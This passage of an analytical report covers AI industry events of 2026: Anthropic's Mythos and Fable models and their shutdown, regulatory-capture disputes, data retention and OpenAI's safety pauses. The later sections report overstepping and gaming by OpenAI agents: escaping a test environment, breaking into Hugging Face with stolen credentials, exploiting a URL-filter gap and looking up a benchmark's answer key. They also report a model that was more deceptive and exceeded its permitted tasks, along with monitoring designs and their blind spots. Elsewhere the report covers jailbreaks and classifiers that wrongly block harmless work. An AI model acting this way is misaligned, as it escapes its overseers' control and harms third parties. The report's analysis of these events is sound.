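To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared models' scores with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent confidence interval: three to thirteen months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five). The intervals overlap, so the size of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is uncertain, but there is little doubt that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. Some skeptics objected that GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos on several tests. Epoch explains that some testers used an earlier, weaker version of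 Mythos Preview, and that both models came close to the maximum score on several benchmarks, which hid the difference between them.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. No available benchmark was hard enough, so Epoch counted the serious flaws that 21 organizations recorded each month. The total was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had just given away a lot of free computing, so the organizations may have searched more. As a hypothetical example, if an older model found one serious flaw for every $10,000 spent on searching, a company that raised its budget from $100,000 to $360,000 would go from 10 flaws to 36 without a better model, which is about the rise recorded in May.

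Software that other AI tools had already searched offers a fairer comparison. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had used several such tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos as capable as elite security researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaw. Mythos can check a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it, so it does seem to raise fewer false alarms, which saves people a lot of work.

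Anthropic was therefore right about exploitation, but the thousands of flaws it found are less impressive than they sound, because older models might have found many of them on the same budget. Epoch concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'." If so, Altman's charge amounts to a complaint that Anthropic profited from an accurate warning.

Epoch's figures also show how much time the restriction could gain. A typical developer keeping to the trend would match Mythos Preview about seven months later, in November 2026, and OpenAI might do so after about four months. Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale after nine weeks.

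### The June shutdown

On June 9 Anthropic released the new model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for everyone, and its classifiers were so cautious that they blocked many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before the launch. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to catch misuse, and said this policy hurt it with customers.

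Two days later Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told the White House that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but it refused. At 5:21 p.m. the government sent an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, from using either version. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both versions for all customers that night. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

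Anthropic said the jailbreak was trivial. It reviewed Amazon's report and found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also persuaded Fable to demonstrate an attack on one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. But a source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Amazon had about $8 billion invested in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and stood to lose from a shutdown, so its report is difficult to dismiss as a competitor's trick.

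Anthropic's own warnings had given the government a reason to single it out. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none passed the bar Mythos had set. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026) reproduces a post in which David Sacks, who had recently left the White House, reminded his followers that Anthropic itself had promoted the idea of Mythos as a cyberweapon in need of regulation. Fortune (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have avoided the crisis by talking to Washington differently.

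The company's warnings were probably not the whole explanation. Later that month the government also told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, as *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5* notes, even though Altman had mocked Anthropic's warnings in April. Officials seem to have cared about what the models could do, whatever their makers said.

The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1, 19 days after it became unavailable. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to proactively look for and address security risks. The company trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also rejects more harmless programming requests. It also began drafting a common scale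 for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. One criterion is how much a jailbreak lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would have scored near zero on that criterion.

The shutdown hurt Anthropic, but it is poor evidence that the April warning was sincere. Such harm is evidence of sincerity only if the company expected it when it gave the warning. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company. It did know by then that the administration was hostile, so it took some risk by drawing attention to a dangerous product. The damage may also have been small. The forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares by late May 2027 from about 88 percent to 78 percent, and Anthropic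 went public in November 2026.

### Sacks and regulatory capture

Sacks had accused Anthropic of profiting from fear long before Mythos. On October 14, 2025, while he was still the White House's AI adviser, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks also held it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem." According to 404 Media, he was replying to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, whose essay called AI "a real and mysterious creature." Clark called the attack "perplexing." LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman came to the company's defense, Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

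A week later Dario Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic agreed with the administration on most things and would prefer one national standard to a patchwork of state laws. It had opposed only one provision of Trump's 2025 budget bill, a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. He added that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

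The Senate vote weakens the claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation, since 99 senators of both parties are unlikely to have followed one company's lead. Amodei's point about startups is less convincing. Anthropic wants startups that build products on Claude to do well, but it has no such interest in startups that train rival models, which are the ones regulatory capture would hurt.

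According to Fortune (2026), the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast in August 2026 that Amodei had told people Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sacks called that "hubristic" and repeated the charge. Anthropic denies it.

### What Anthropic asked legislators for

Anthropic's lobbying on three state bills gives a fair test of the capture charge.

California's SB 1047 (2024) would have required safety testing for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic had already published its Responsible Scaling Policy and was better prepared for such a law than most companies, so if it were seeking regulatory capture, it should have welcomed a strict version. Instead, Anthropic (2024) sent the legislature a letter headed "Support if amended," which asked lawmakers to focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused rather than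 on enforcement before any harm occurred (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The legislature made many of the changes, including dropping a proposed state agency and narrowing the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before a disaster.

In a second letter, on August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill." The company wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though it was not certain. This letter's heading gave only the bill's number and its author's name, without the word "support." Newsom vetoed the bill.

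People who want strict regulation regard this as a betrayal. By their count, Anthropic got five of its nine requests in full and three in part, and still would not formally ask the governor to sign. They also point out that Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that the law should require tests and audits during training. Defenders answer that Anthropic was trying to turn a strong bill that could not become law into a weaker one that could. According to KQED, Amodei's explanation is that precise mandatory tests would have been too rigid and would soon have gone out of date. That is a reasonable worry about tests, but it does not explain why the state should have to wait for a catastrophe, or the imminent threat of one, before it can sue a company with bad safety practices.

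New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, objected that the bill was too broad and might impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor violations, which he called a real risk to smaller companies. But the bill applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their models, and its supporters accused him of repeating the industry lobby's talking points. Sacks accused Anthropic of harming small companies four months after Clark had criticized the bill on their behalf. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a revised version, closer to a new California law, in December, and Amodei has since listed New York's law among those that Anthropic backed.

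The California law was SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to endorse it openly, according to The Decoder, which also mentions reports that OpenAI had used legal threats to pressure the bill's supporters. Anthropic said it would have preferred federal rules but that AI would keep advancing before Washington acted. The capture theory fits best here because SB 53 required little that Anthropic was not already doing. The fit is imperfect, though, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published frameworks and would also find the law easy to follow.

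### Who would pay

SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic supported this exemption and proposed an early version of it, which is the best evidence in its favor, because regulatory capture usually works by putting fixed costs on small competitors. The law may still be hard on a company that has just outgrown the exemption. If complying cost $10 million a year, a hypothetical figure, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 2 percent of it on compliance. Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was $7 billion in October 2025, would spend about 0.14 percent, and Google's share would be negligible. An incumbent gains something from such a law, but few companies are near the threshold, and the startups Sacks was defending are mostly far below it.

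Both sides also spend money on elections. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes most state regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025, about six times as much. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Anthropic's gift could reflect conviction or self-interest, but if it was meant to buy favorable regulation, opponents had raised far more to prevent it.

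The charge of regulatory capture has become stronger since Sacks first made it, because Anthropic now asks for more. After the June shutdown, it promised government testers early access to its most capable models and offered them staff and computing power. It also called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers. Someone familiar with the export order told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime." Licensing suits a company that can assign whole teams to deal with regulators, while a new developer would have to find the same people and money.

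### What each kind of company would do

| What Anthropic did | Would a self-interested company do it? | Would a sincere company do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warned about Mythos and limited access to it | Yes, for publicity or because the model was expensive to run | Yes |
| Let British government researchers test it | Yes, if it expected a good result | Yes |
| Sold a model of the same class nine weeks later | Yes | Only if it trusted the safeguards |
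| Lobbied against enforcement before harm in SB 1047 | Yes | Only if it thought the bill unworkable |
| Proposed exempting smaller companies from SB 53 | Not if it wanted to burden startups | Yes |
| Asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases | Perhaps, if it expected to pass more easily than its rivals | Yes |

Most of this conduct fits either motive. The exemption in SB 53 counts against the claim that Anthropic was out to hurt startups. The lobbying over SB 1047 counts against the idea that Anthropic will accept whatever regulation safety requires. It also counts against Sacks's view, because Anthropic had an opportunity to get heavy rules and asked for lighter ones. Critics who say Anthropic wants too much regulation and those who say it wants too little could both be describing a company that likes rules close to its existing practice. But a sincere company might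 also like such rules because it believes its practice is about right.

Anthropic could set itself apart by backing a rule that would cost it more than its competitors, or by holding back a model after rivals had released something as powerful. The law it now wants, which would let the government block unsafe releases, is the closest it has come to doing either. In 2024 it argued against letting the state act before a catastrophe. Anthropic could answer that the danger has grown, and Epoch's figures on exploitation support that. But the government had already shown in June that it could shut down Anthropic's best model in an afternoon without a detailed explanation. After that, even a company that cared only about profit would prefer a statute with clear procedures.

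## What safety sells to business customers

Anthropic's warnings about its own models have caused it trouble in Washington, but its reputation for caution may win it customers. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic told investors that its emphasis on safety may attract businesses, and that it could lose customers if they stopped seeing it as focused on safety. Companies going public list almost anything that might hurt sales, so the passage shows that Anthropic values this reputation but is weak evidence of how many customers chose the company because of it.

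More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 the year before, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

### What a corporate buyer means by "safe"

A company that buys AI usually needs approval from its lawyers and security team and, in banking or medicine, must also satisfy its regulators. On its *Claude Enterprise* sales page, Anthropic promises these people control over who can use the system, compliance with their audit and data retention policies, and one security review covering several products. Most of their questions concern data, and *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reduces them to where the AI company stores the data, how long it keeps it, and what it does with it, such as training on it or showing it to staff.

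Buyers also want a supplier that won't embarrass them and a model that works when they need it and refuses predictably. An insurer can work around a model that never discusses drug doses, but it would struggle with one that refuses to process one claim in fifty for no visible reason.

Very little of this has to do with preventing a catastrophe. A developer could satisfy every item on a bank's checklist while training a model it can't control, or fail because it stores data in the wrong country despite having excellent defenses against bioweapons. The two kinds of safety overlap mainly in security, since the same precautions help protect a bank's files and the model's weights from thieves.

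A company's safety stance can also make it a riskier supplier. When Fable 5 was shut down in June, customers lost Anthropic's best product overnight. Anthropic has warned that similar government action could happen again and could damage its standing with existing and prospective customers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Its red lines with the Pentagon and its warnings about Mythos helped to create the kind of supplier risk that cautious purchasing departments try to avoid.

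### What buyers told Morning Consult

The most detailed survey evidence on business buyers comes from the polling firm Morning Consult. In *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Advantage*, Pink reports on the firm's survey of business managers who control budgets and managers who choose technology. The survey measured how strongly they linked each of eight AI brands with 18 needs that might lead a company to buy AI, such as governance that will pass an audit.

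The main scores show whether buyers link a brand with a need more or less often than its overall prominence would predict. Anthropic scored +6 among business managers for audit-ready governance and +6 among technology managers for "governed innovation." It scored +3 for reliability among business managers, compared with -1 for OpenAI and -5 for Google. Its highest score was +11 among technology managers, for helping an organization agree on how to adopt AI.

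A brand can score higher than a rival even when fewer buyers associate it with the quality in question. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 percent of buyers would be expected to associate Anthropic with audits, given its size, and 16 percent do. For Google, the expected share is 50 percent and the actual share is 45 percent. Anthropic scores +6 and Google -5, yet almost three times as many buyers associate Google with audits. Anthropic had the smallest overall presence in buyers' minds of the eight brands, and about half of the buyers had never used it. The survey therefore shows what Anthropic is known for among people who know it.

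Anthropic scored only -1 among business managers and +1 among technology managers on "trustworthy AI," the need that most often brings buyers into the market, despite marketing itself as trustworthy. Those scores are about what a company of its size would get with no special reputation. On delivering measurable value, it scored -7 and -5. Buyers seem to associate Anthropic with good controls and paperwork, but hardly with its broader claim to be the trustworthy AI company.

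Pink gives no sample size or survey dates, so the differences of one to three points may be noise. Morning Consult also sells brand advice, and the article ends by recommending that Anthropic do more brand building, including "emotional storytelling." That is a reason to discount the recommendations more than the scores, because several of the scores are unflattering to a potential client.

### What businesses paid for

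Payment records are better evidence than opinions, though they don't show why customers buy. Ramp, which issues corporate cards, reports each month what share of its business customers pay each AI company by card or invoice. Those customers aren't a random sample of American firms, and its figures undercount Google, which includes Gemini in its office software at no extra charge.

According to Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, Anthropic's share of these businesses rose from one in 25 in February 2025 to almost one in four a year later. Anthropic passed OpenAI in April 2026.

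| 2026 | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI | Pay any AI company | Pay both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% | 50.4% | 15.4% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | 50.6% | 16.1% |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | 55.9% | 28.5% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 56.8% | 28.6% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. If 44.8 percent of businesses pay Anthropic and 40.6 percent pay OpenAI, but only 56.8 percent pay any AI company, at least 28.6 percent must pay both, which is nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers. A business that objected to OpenAI's conduct would be unlikely to keep paying it, so Anthropic's ethics cannot have led most of its customers to reject its main rival.

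The timing also limits how much the Pentagon dispute can explain. Anthropic gained 4.9 percentage points in February, 6.3 in March and 3.8 in April, and the break with the Pentagon came only on February 27. If February and April show the ordinary pace, the dispute added at most about two points in March, and a better product or more publicity could account for some of that. The blacklisting did not scare businesses away, though. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, concluded in *What drives AI adoption?* that they had "shrugged it off," although a judge had suspended the blacklisting before the end of March.

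Kharazian has made the best case that something besides performance helped Anthropic. In March he judged Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, roughly comparable to OpenAI's Codex, which was cheaper. Anthropic was also short of computing power and was rationing customers' use. Yet about 70 percent of the first-time business buyers who chose between the two companies picked Anthropic. In most markets for business software, the cheaper of two similar products wins. Kharazian suggested that Claude had become "cool," and that choosing it might be a sign of identity, as the color of a message bubble is for iPhone owners.

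Kharazian's argument shows that price and benchmark scores don't explain everything, but being seen as cool is different from being seen as safe. Engineers may have preferred Claude Code for qualities that benchmarks don't measure, or because their colleagues already used it. Kharazian notes that Anthropic was popular early on with the engineers and enthusiasts who introduce AI to a firm.

Most of the other evidence points to coding. Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. One percent of businesses supplied 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earned from Ramp's customers, and most of those businesses were venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's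 revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Buyers who mainly wanted a dependable supplier would have less reason to adopt new models so quickly.

Anthropic's customers are also concentrated in a few industries, which offer mixed evidence on whether safety attracts buyers. In March, Anthropic led OpenAI by 63 percent to 54 among software and other information companies, 52 to 46 in finance and 47 to 44 in professional services. Finance and professional services handle confidential data, so a reputation for security may well have helped there. But Anthropic's widest lead was in software, and OpenAI was ahead in every other industry. Among venture-backed companies, which are rarely the most cautious buyers, Anthropic led by 66 to 59.

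The Indian Express reports that customers who had spent $100 a year earlier were spending about $900, while Anthropic's total revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year before. The periods don't match exactly, but the figures imply that roughly two-thirds of revenue came from customers Anthropic already had a year earlier. A reputation for safety might win a customer's first contract, but it doesn't easily explain why spending then rose ninefold.

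### When performance slipped and prices fell

Ramp's economist warned in May that Anthropic could lose its lead. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes frequent outages, usage limits and growing dissatisfaction with Claude's answers. A business buyer would see all of these as failures of reliability, the kind of safety it cares about most. Anthropic still gained customers in the month they occurred.

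Cost was a bigger threat. In Axios's *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant said one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, who runs the household appliance company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models was "existential." By August, freely downloadable models handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel, up from 13 percent in April, but Anthropic still received almost two-thirds of the money spent there. Developers apparently sent routine work to cheap models and paid Anthropic for the difficult jobs.

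Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 145 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third. Zvi Mowshowitz blames the quality of its models compared with rivals', including unpopular versions of Claude Opus and an impressive new model from OpenAI. He also blames the rule on keeping customers' data. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20 percent in September, after OpenAI made far larger price cuts in July.

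In October, SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, made the fastest gains among Ramp's businesses, with its share rising from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. Kharazian thinks it is following Anthropic's path, with a strong coding product and then a popular agent for everyone else. If a rival can copy Anthropic's rise without a reputation for caution, Anthropic's reputation was probably not the main cause of its rise.

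Safety more likely works as an entry requirement. A supplier that fails a bank's security review loses the sale however good its model is, and the bank chooses among the remaining suppliers by quality and price. The finance and health care clients who pushed Salesforce toward Claude in 2025 fit this pattern, since they wanted a secure product. On this view, Anthropic's reputation helped it qualify as a supplier in regulated industries and helped much less elsewhere.

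### The fight over keeping data

In 2026, a dispute over data retention forced business customers to choose between their own idea of safety and Anthropic's. Many regulated companies had bought Claude under "zero data retention." Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that under this arrangement, prompts and answers are analyzed and then discarded. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, it withdrew that option for its most powerful models and began storing prompts and answers for 30 days. According to an Anthropic help page (2026), the change affected only organizations with a zero-retention arrangement, because the company already kept consumers' conversations.

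Anthropic's reason was that a skilled attacker can spread a break-in across many sessions and accounts. One account might ask how a company's login page works, another for help with a script, and a third how to compress a large file. Each request looks innocent, so software that examines requests one at a time and then deletes them will miss the pattern. Anthropic also wanted to catch criminals using credentials stolen from its business customers. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it said it did not want to train on the data.

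Customers had practical objections to data retention. A bank that lets another company hold its data may have to notify its own clients and rewrite contracts, and a law firm may face rules on who can read privileged documents. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial, medical and legal organizations could not adopt the models. It also says that storing the data would violate European privacy law. That claim is too broad, because the law regulates storage but does not forbid it.

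Anthropic had predicted in a report that the policy would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)," as Metz notes in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. That makes the policy a better costly signal than the April warning about Mythos, because Anthropic expected the cost and accepted it. But the cost was limited because the policy didn't cover the latest Opus, which regulated customers could buy instead.

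Competitors did not follow Anthropic in adopting the stricter safeguard. In August its main rival, OpenAI, announced its own version of zero retention for its advanced models, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. That gave customers a way to avoid Anthropic's safeguard, and within a month Anthropic was changing course, the opposite of a race to the top. Anthropic later conceded in its S-1 that some customers may have gone elsewhere.

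Anthropic's answer, announced in September and first rolled out on November 23, was to let customers hold the data themselves. It developed the system with more than 100 of them, including the largest US banks. It works as follows:

1. The customer keeps 30 days of prompts and answers in its own cloud account and holds the encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider, scans the stored data from time to time for signs of a serious attack or stolen credentials.
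3. If it finds something, the customer receives an alert with details of the conversations and decides what to do.
4. Anthropic receives an alert too, but can't see the conversations.

This keeps the most important part of the June policy, the ability to find patterns across time and accounts, while removing most of what customers disliked. It is weaker when the attacker works for the customer or the customer is careless, because the wrong people may then be deciding what to do about the alert. Help Net Security also points out that customers now have to find staff to review the alerts.

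Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention while it built the system. For those customers, it temporarily gave up the monitoring it had described as necessary for detecting sophisticated misuse. The risk may have been small if they were well-run banks, but Anthropic had cited theft of such companies' credentials as one of the dangers.

Anthropic says its customers "generally understood the safety and security value" of storing data. But many would not give up some privacy for protection that mostly benefits other people. OpenAI is already going further by testing a system that would prevent it from seeing customers' data even while its models process it.

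### Refusals

Business customers also complained that Claude refused too many requests. Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cautious classifiers after the June shutdown. The classifiers had the greatest effect on the engineering teams that pay the most, because code written to test a company's defenses can look much like code written to attack it.

Even an accurate filter produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's accounts send a million requests in a month, and 100 of them come from a criminal using a stolen account. A filter that catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly blocks 1 percent of honest requests will stop 99 attacks and about 10,000 honest requests. If Anthropic relaxed the filter to catch 90 percent of attacks and block 0.5 percent of honest requests, it would block about 5,000 fewer honest requests and miss nine more attacks. The company's engineers would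 notice fewer blocked requests at once, but the company might never learn about the extra attacks.

CX Today reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it said it was taking steps to address customers' feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards." The mention of safeguards suggests that it loosened its filters. That may have been sensible if most of what the old filters blocked was honest work. But customers can count wrongful refusals and not prevented attacks, so their complaints will nearly always push a developer toward weaker filters.

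## The claims of rival companies

Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes how, in September 2026, OpenAI presented itself as more cautious than Anthropic, which was loosening Claude's filters to please business customers. Anthropic said its updated models would interrupt medical and biological questions 85 percent less often, and some users' cybersecurity work about 60 percent less often. OpenAI said its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. OpenAI would at first give only trusted testers the strongest of those abilities, and it warned that its safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate work. Five months earlier, Altman had mocked Anthropic for announcing a restricted model in much the same way.

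### OpenAI pauses its training

In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the company's response. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. The reasons were the break-in and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability.

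The post also revealed that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not watched every run in which a model used software tools. Under the new system, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which investigate it. If staff receive a top-priority alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the run.

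OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20 percent to the computing power used to run it. This is an estimate of a running cost, not a commitment like the fifth of its computing power that OpenAI promised its safety team in 2023. But a company is more likely to keep paying for a system that protects it from its own models.

OpenAI said the changes came at "great cost." Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions. The delay to the largest training run probably cost far more, but OpenAI gave no figure for it.

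### The escape in September

A second escape led to a broader pause. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that it happened on September 20, while OpenAI was training an agent to search for information using a stored copy of the web. The agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it tried and failed to reach other search engines. Then it guessed that the question came from a published test of search skills, downloaded the test from the stored copy and looked for the answer there. It also found a gap in OpenAI's filter on internet addresses and used it to query a public chatbot.

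OpenAI had written a safety case for this training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. This one wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and it also assumed that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

Two layers of protection may be weaker than they look on paper. In a hypothetical example, a model escapes in one run in 100 and monitoring misses one escape in ten. If the two failures are unrelated, one run in 1,000 ends in an unnoticed escape. But a model is most likely to escape by a route nobody thought of, so probably nobody is monitoring it. In the worst case, monitoring misses every escape, and the figure is one in 100.

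The safety case still helped OpenAI see which assumption had failed and gave it a reason to stop. The company ended the run and abandoned that model, although its training had correctly penalized the behavior. It then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Teams of AI agents attacked the repaired system and found more flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), but OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough.

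During that pause OpenAI also canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. The decision hurt OpenAI's competitive position, because Anthropic had a clear lead among the strongest models at the time, according to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. But Altman said on CNBC that the cancellation was the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. He was probably right, which makes the cancellation weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe. Customers don't want an agent that lies about what it has done, so a careless company might have held the model back too.

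OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) turns these responses into a procedure. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before customers get it. During research, when OpenAI knows least about how a model behaves, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. Later it relies more on the model to behave well.

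The document commits OpenAI to less than Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy did. OpenAI says it will hold models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, but it writes those standards and can change them. Its internal safety advisers "may" review the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. However, OpenAI had already stopped training twice without a promise to do so, while Anthropic had a commitment to pause for more than two years and never needed to act on it. Outsiders learn more from an actual pause than from a promise to pause, but OpenAI's pauses give no assurance that it will stop again before an accident.

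### Three dismissals

Around the start of October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the testing group OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI said it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes he was fired for warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

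OpenAI replied on October 9 that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what they described in an open letter, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. The statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, does not specify the breach.

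Outsiders can't tell which account is true. An employer may have legal reasons to keep quiet about a dismissal, and passing confidential material to an outsider can be a serious offense even when the outsider means well. But Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to put its specific concerns in writing. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most commentators outside the company believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record. He accepts that the few public facts fit anything from a firing on a pretext to one OpenAI could not avoid. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including that it keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, but Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it.

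The auditors were a better test of OpenAI's claims. On September 12 Altman had said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators more access, which he described as "employee-like." In November OpenAI named four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

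The access is narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI will also remove confidential information before the assessors publish. The company replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The program still lets outsiders see training data and unreleased models, but an approved list does little to reassure staff who wonder whether talking to METR could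 cost them their jobs.

### Copying Anthropic, or reacting to accidents?

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 partly fits Anthropic's theory of a race to the top, but most of the steps OpenAI took followed an accident or government pressure.

| OpenAI's step | What had just happened | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Paused some training, August | Break-in at Hugging Face | Disclosed its own pause two weeks later |
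| Promised evaluators "employee-like" access, September | Details of the break-in had come out, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with dire warnings | Had said it would expand evaluators' access |
| Paused again, September 20 to October 1 | A model had reached the internet | Had already paused after its own accidents |
| Canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in its own tests | Had kept Mythos Preview off general sale in April |
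| Ended live internet access in frontier training | Two escapes | Had begun restricting access too |
| Named four outside assessors, November | California had sued OpenAI, which had also accepted independent assessments in an accord with the White House | Had promised a similar program |

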